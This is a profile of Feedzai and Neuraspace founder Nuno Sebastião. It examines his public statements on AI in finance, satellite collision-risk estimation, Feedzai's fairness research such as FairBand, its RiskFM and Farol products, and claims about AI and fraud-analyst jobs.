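Sebastião returned to the space business in 2020, when he founded Neuraspace, provided its initial funding and hired managers to run it. The company helps satellite operators avoid collisions with debris and other satellites. In March 2022 it raised €2.5 million from Armilar, one of Feedzai's first investors. Sebastião was chairman at the time, and Chiara Manfletti, the first president of the Portuguese Space Agency, led the team as chief operating officer.

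Radars, telescopes and lasers track where a satellite and a piece of debris are. Software works out both orbits, projects them forward and looks for close approaches. Since no measurement is exact, the prediction for each object is a cloud of possible positions, and the risk is the chance that the two objects actually touch. When the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the objects, a standard approximation is:

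P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted distance between them at their closest point, and σ is the uncertainty in that prediction. In an invented example where R is 5 metres, d is 200 metres and σ is 100 metres, the risk is about 1 in 5,900. Operators often move a satellite when the risk exceeds roughly 1 in 10,000, so they would probably use fuel to move this one. If better tracking halves the uncertainty and the predicted distance stays the same, the risk drops to about 1 in 600,000 and the satellite can stay where it is.

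This is why Neuraspace combines data from several kinds of sensor. It also uses machine learning to predict risks and recommends manoeuvres to the operator. Armilar (2022) claimed that the technology had already produced 22% fewer false positives, but did not name the system it was compared with.

In the same announcement, Sebastião promised that Neuraspace "will do for Space what Feedzai is doing for Finance". This is a fair description of the product, since both companies sell cautious institutions risk estimates for rare and expensive events and try to spare them false alarms and manual work.

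The comparison is weaker for the technology. Feedzai's models learn from large numbers of past frauds, but satellites have collided so rarely that Neuraspace has almost no collisions to learn from and has to rely much more on physics. Unlike fraudsters, debris doesn't change its behaviour to avoid detection. A satellite operator usually has hours or days to decide, while a bank has a fraction of a second.

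Neuraspace is much smaller than Feedzai but well past the experimental stage. Luxembourg Space Agency's *Neuraspace*, a directory entry that the company seems to have largely written itself, gives a total of close to 500 satellites and names Spire, GomSpace and Open Cosmos among the customers. Neuraspace also works on a European military project to track objects in space. Under an ESA contract, it is integrating its platform into the agency's Space Debris Office, which looks after more than 20 ESA satellites and is based at ESOC, where Sebastião used to work.

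Much of this depends on public money. The entry lists a €25 million debris project with European recovery funding, ten times what Armilar invested in 2022. Feedzai also relied on grants early on, so public funding alone doesn't count against the comparison. But Feedzai was selling to large payment companies within a few years, and Neuraspace's market has far fewer customers.

### Advisory posts and an award

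Sebastião has also been a director of ANJE, the Portuguese association of young entrepreneurs, and an adviser to the investment firms Oak HC/FT, Armilar and PruVen. It is unclear when he held these posts or whether he still holds any of them. Oak and Armilar both invested in Feedzai, and he said in 2022 that Armilar had been on its board since 2011, so advising them is partly an extension of his main job.

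In 2017, London Business School gave him an award that Feedzai calls "Entrepreneur of the Year". Other sources name it differently, so this may not be the official title.

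## What Sebastião has said about AI in finance, 2017 to 2026

Sebastião has spoken publicly about AI since about 2017, nearly always while selling it. He mostly speaks in general terms about opportunity and trust, and leaves the technical claims to colleagues, especially Bizarro.

### Early remarks

Around 2017, London Business School quoted him as saying that "AI is eating software", adapting Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen's line that software was eating the world. Around then he also said that AI augments workers and does not replace them, a claim he returned to in 2025. His warning to TopMBA about harming loyal customers dates from about the same time.

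Figures he once gave at a Money20/20 payments conference help to explain that warning. He said fraud took almost US$16 billion out of US$30 trillion in electronic payments, according to FF News' *Money 20/20 Day 3 Review*. That is about five cents in every US$100, so honest payments far outweigh fraudulent ones.

From 2018, as an adviser to Oak HC/FT, Sebastião raised concerns about data privacy, biased models and explainability, which is the ability to give the reasons for a model's decision. All three reappeared in 2025 in Feedzai's framework for responsible AI.

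### The argument about trust

His fullest statement on AI is *The Future of AI Depends on Trust*, an essay he published on Feedzai's website on 28 March 2025. It followed the HumanX conference in Las Vegas, where he had discussed AI on stage with former US vice president Kamala Harris. According to a notice on the page, Feedzai may use AI to improve the phrasing of its posts, so the exact wording may not be his.

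Sebastião argues that AI can change whole industries only if people adopt it, and that they will not adopt AI they don't trust. He says trust has to be earned through openness and careful work, and that the people who build the systems are the ones who can earn it. He calls them "AI stewards", a role Harris had urged on the audience, and says they should build in fairness, security and accountability from the start. He concludes that the companies that take responsibility now will define AI's future. He answers the objection that this would slow them down by saying that trust drives innovation, and he quotes Harris calling the choice between safety and innovation a false one.

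The premise about adoption is the weakest. Feedzai sells to banks, so the bank is the customer that has to trust the software. Someone whose card the bank declines has probably never heard of Feedzai and can't opt out of the fraud score. A bank could be happy with a model that treats some of its customers badly. The moral case for building fair systems would still be good, but the market would not necessarily reward building them.

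Sebastião also promoted the Responsible AI Landscape, HumanX's attempt, with contributions from Feedzai, to map companies that build AI responsibly. He wanted it to hold companies to higher standards but did not explain who would check them.

Feedzai has a commercial interest in all this, and Bizarro has been more open about it. He argued in *The Future of AI and Trust* (May 2025) that AI was becoming a commodity and that trust mattered as much as price or performance when customers could easily switch.

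### The TRUST framework

Bizarro presented the framework at HumanX. Feedzai (2025) aimed it at companies building generative AI, although many of its examples come from the company's work on fraud models. That November, Bizarro (2025) added a questionnaire in a keynote talk, *Responsible AI & The TRUST Framework*. The table combines the three versions.

| Element | What it requires in practice | Feedzai's example |
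|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Explain decisions, record where data came from, tell people when they are dealing with AI | TimeSHAP, which alters parts of a sequence of events to find what drove a score |
| Robust | Run stress tests and simulated attacks before launch, then watch for declining performance | Models that stayed accurate early in the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Unbiased | Audit for bias regularly, plan how to reduce it, involve people with different perspectives | Aequitas Flow, an open-source audit tool |
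| Secure | Test defences against intruders, encrypt sensitive data, comply with privacy law | Three independent audits a year |
| Tested | Try out the whole system, including its users, and run it in a "shadow" environment before launch | An experiment with fraud analysts |

By November, "Unbiased" had become "Universal", which also covers access for people with disabilities. Bizarro had also added a question to ask first: whether the problem needs AI at all.

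The questionnaire has no pass mark. A bank could audit its model regularly and write a plan for reducing bias, and still refuse many more honest customers in one group than in another.

The analyst experiment, which Feedzai researchers published in 2021, casts some doubt on the first element. The researchers asked real fraud analysts to judge transactions using only the transaction data, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation of the score. With explanations, the analysts decided faster than with the data alone, but less accurately. Perhaps a plausible explanation made them look less closely.

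Sebastião has argued that explainability is essential in financial services, according to the summary of his Fintech One-On-One interview, *Nuno Sebastião, CEO of Feedzai, on completely rethinking fraud management*. He could be right, since a refused customer or a regulator may need a reason even if it doesn't help the analyst, and a different kind of explanation might work better. But a bank shouldn't assume that explanations improve decisions. Money20/20's *Five Principles to Build Trustworthy Finance w/ Feedzai CEO Nuno Sebastiao* describes the broader case he made for five principles of trustworthy finance at Money20/20 Asia, in a discussion with a banking executive from Amazon's cloud business.

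### When a model is less fair to one group

Suppose a bank has two groups of 10,000 honest customers each. Its model wrongly refuses 200 people in the first group and 500 in the second, which are false-positive rates of 2% and 5%. A manager who looks only at the total sees 700 refusals among 20,000 customers, or 3.5%, and may find nothing wrong.

Feedzai's researchers measure the gap by dividing the lower rate by the higher one. Here the result is 0.4, and equal rates would give 1. The bank could reach 1 by bringing both groups to 3.5%, which would refuse 150 fewer people in the second group and 150 more in the first. It could also reach 1 by raising the first group's rate to 5%, which would help nobody. The ratio is therefore of little use without the number of people refused.

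Deleting age or sex from the data doesn't solve the problem of bias. The model can often pick up the same pattern from other information, and, as Bizarro pointed out, the bank can't measure the bias without those fields.

Equal false-positive rates are also only one definition of fairness. Suppose both groups now have a false-positive rate of 3%, which gives 300 false alarms in each, and the model catches 60% of the fraudsters in each. If the first group has 100 fraudsters and the second has 300, the model raises 60 correct alarms in the first and 180 in the second. An alarm is then wrong 83% of the time in the first group and 63% of the time in the second. Bizarro also said in his keynote that where the underlying rates differ, a company can't optimise for several definitions at once and has to choose one.

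### FairBand

*A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) introduced FairBand, a method that searches for models that are both accurate and fair. Its five authors include Bizarro but not Sebastião. The same team reported a test on bank data in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021).

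Before engineers train a fraud model, they have to choose its settings, such as the type of model and the share of fraud cases in the training data. They normally try hundreds of combinations and keep the model that catches the most fraud. FairBand gives each model a combined grade instead:

grade = α × (share of fraud caught) + (1 − α) × (fairness ratio)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy counts compared with fairness. To save computing time, FairBand starts by training 81 models on about 1% of the data and keeps the best 27. It trains those on three times as much data, then the best nine on three times as much again, and so on until it trains a single model on all the data. FairBand also runs searches that start with fewer models and more data, because a good model may do poorly on a small sample.

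In a variant called FB-auto, the computer sets the weight itself at each step:

α = 0.5 × (average fairness ratio − average share of fraud caught) + 0.5

If the models so far catch a lot of fraud but treat groups unequally, α falls and fairness gets more weight in the next selection.

The bank data covered more than 500,000 real account applications over six months, about 1% of them fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, a criminal opens an account under a stolen or invented identity and runs up its credit line. The researchers wanted to catch as much fraud as possible while refusing fewer than 5% of honest applicants, and they compared refusal rates between age groups.

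On test data, averaged over 15 runs, the models from the standard search caught 68.4% of the fraud and had a fairness ratio of 0.352. FB-auto's models caught 64.0%, with a ratio of 0.742. Cruz and colleagues describe this as a 111% improvement in fairness for a 6% drop in performance. They calculated that the bank would approve 411 more honest older applicants each month.

The fairer models would miss about 37 more of the roughly 830 fraudulent applications the bank receives each month. Both searches also had the same 5% ceiling, so some of the older applicants' gain probably came from treating younger ones less favorably, as when both groups in the example move to 3.5%.

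The results also depend heavily on the weight, α. With α fixed at 0.5, FairBand reached a fairness ratio of 0.813 but caught only 52.6% of the fraud. A bank using FairBand still has to decide how much extra fraud it will accept for equal treatment.

Feedzai has since made the trade-off sound easier than this. In a 2025 slide, Bizarro described the need to choose between fairness and performance as "not the case anymore". The 2021 paper, which Bizarro co-wrote, reports a "known inverse relation" between the two. Its results support the more modest claim that this bank could gain a lot of fairness for a fairly small loss of accuracy.

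Another Feedzai team, again including Bizarro, studied where the unfairness comes from, also using account-opening data. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) concluded that it arises from the way a model interacts with biases in the data, not from either alone. Simple corrections to the training data evened out the error rates under some kinds of bias but failed under more complex ones.

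These papers are now several years old. Feedzai's other tools include FairGBM, which builds fairness into training, and Fair-OBNC, which adjusts the data before training. The company has also released a data set of predictions by 50 simulated fraud analysts on 30,000 cases, FF News reported. Researchers can use it to study when a model should leave a decision to a person.

### RiskFM and Farol

Feedzai (2026) announced RiskFM on 24 March 2026. It is a foundation model, meaning Feedzai trains it once on a broad collection of data and then adapts it to particular tasks. The data is in tables and covers account openings, payments, transfers and money-laundering checks.

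Data scientists normally choose by hand which patterns a fraud model checks, and train it on a single bank's data. RiskFM learns patterns itself from the records of several institutions, so it could spare data scientists much of this work and recognise a type of fraud that a bank has not yet seen. Bizarro said in the announcement that this is harder than building a language model because a customer's next payment is much less predictable than the next word in a sentence, and because fraudsters change their behaviour to avoid detection.

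Feedzai claimed that RiskFM matches carefully tuned models when it has one customer's data and beats them when it learns from several institutions. The announcement includes no error rates to support either claim. Two weeks later, Feedzai's *RiskFM* (2026) described the model as still in research and not ready for general use. The March announcement quotes Bizarro and the chief product officer, Pedro Barata, but not Sebastião.

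On 24 September, Feedzai (2026) announced Farol, an AI agent for fraud analysts that works inside the software they already use. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Agent Farol greift Bank-IT-Teams bei der Betrugsbekämpfung unter die Arme* (2026), it summarises alerts and drafts the reports of suspicious activity that banks send to the authorities. It also finds rules that set off many false alarms without catching any fraud, and suggests better thresholds.

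The last function could help with the problem Sebastião raised in 2017, since fewer bad rules should mean fewer honest customers refused. But Feedzai's figures for Farol measure speed, with 20% less time per alert and draft reports up to 12 times faster. Because explanations made analysts faster but less accurate in one experiment, a bank should also want to know whether analysts who rely on Farol's summaries make more mistakes.

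Sebastião's own appearances in 2026 were more general. The programme for Feedzai's *Fusion Sessions* in June lists him as discussing the next decade of fraud and cybercrime with Alissa Abdullah, Mastercard's deputy chief security officer. Feedzai also listed him for a talk on the future of money and the effects of AI at a September event.

### Customers who send an AI agent

In the Fintech One-On-One interview, Sebastião argued that criminals now target people more than technical systems, because people are the "weakest link in the chain". A scam victim may log in from their usual phone with the right password and send the money willingly. Identity checks don't catch this, so he wants banks to work out what the customer intends.

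Behavioural biometrics may flag an AI agent that banks on a customer's behalf because it doesn't type like the customer, even when it is doing exactly what the customer asked. At a conference in June 2026, two industry leaders warned that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

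On 12 November, in *Your Next Bank Customer Might Not Be Human* (2026), Feedzai announced tools for recognising such agents. The tools are meant to combine what a bank knows from cybersecurity, identity checks and fraud detection.

Feedzai's competitor BioCatch asks the customer to confirm that an agent has permission to act, according to American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready*. According to the same article, banks can accept all agents, block them all, or try to judge each agent's intent and allow the good ones to act within limits, for example up to US$100. Blocking them all is the simplest policy, but as more customers use agents, it will produce more of the false positives that Sebastião has warned about.

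### Jobs

In Feedzai's *AI Isn't Taking Jobs* (December 2025), Sebastião said, "AI isn't replacing fraud fighters. It's turning them into super-analysts." He had made much the same claim around 2017, but this time Feedzai drew on a survey of more than 500 people who work on fraud and financial crime at US banks. Of those who used AI daily, 87% reported catching multiple fraud patterns, compared with 43% of infrequent users. Daily users were also more likely to call their stress manageable.

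The survey can't show that AI caused these differences. Ambitious analysts may adopt new tools sooner, and banks may give them to their best people first. Feedzai also reported that daily users received 64% of the pay rises between 7% and 10%, but its announcement does not include the share of respondents who use AI daily. If that share was also 64%, daily users were no more likely than other respondents to get a rise of that size.

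A larger problem is that a survey of people with jobs misses anyone who lost one or never got one. The case for Farol in 2026 gives some reason to think this omission matters. Feedzai promotes it as a way for fraud teams to handle more cases without extra resources, and Sam Abadir of the research firm IDC told IT Finanzmagazin that work could go faster without additional staff. Ten analysts who spend all their time on alerts could do the work of twelve and a half if each alert took 20% less time.

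A bank with a growing number of alerts might keep all ten analysts and hire no more. Sebastião would then be right that AI had not replaced them, but the bank would have fewer analyst jobs than it would without AI. A bank with a steady number of alerts could cut two posts. Neither Abadir's comment nor Feedzai's sales pitch is evidence that banks have done this, but both make his claim harder to accept as a general forecast.

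### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Sebastião takes no position in his essay on AI regulation, catastrophic risk or slowing AI development, and the published summaries of his interviews don't mention one. His other two posts on Feedzai's website are about RiskOps and the digital euro, according to the company's official biography. He may have taken a position elsewhere. His approval of Harris's remark about safety and innovation doesn't show his view of regulation, because supporters and opponents of strict AI laws could both agree with it.
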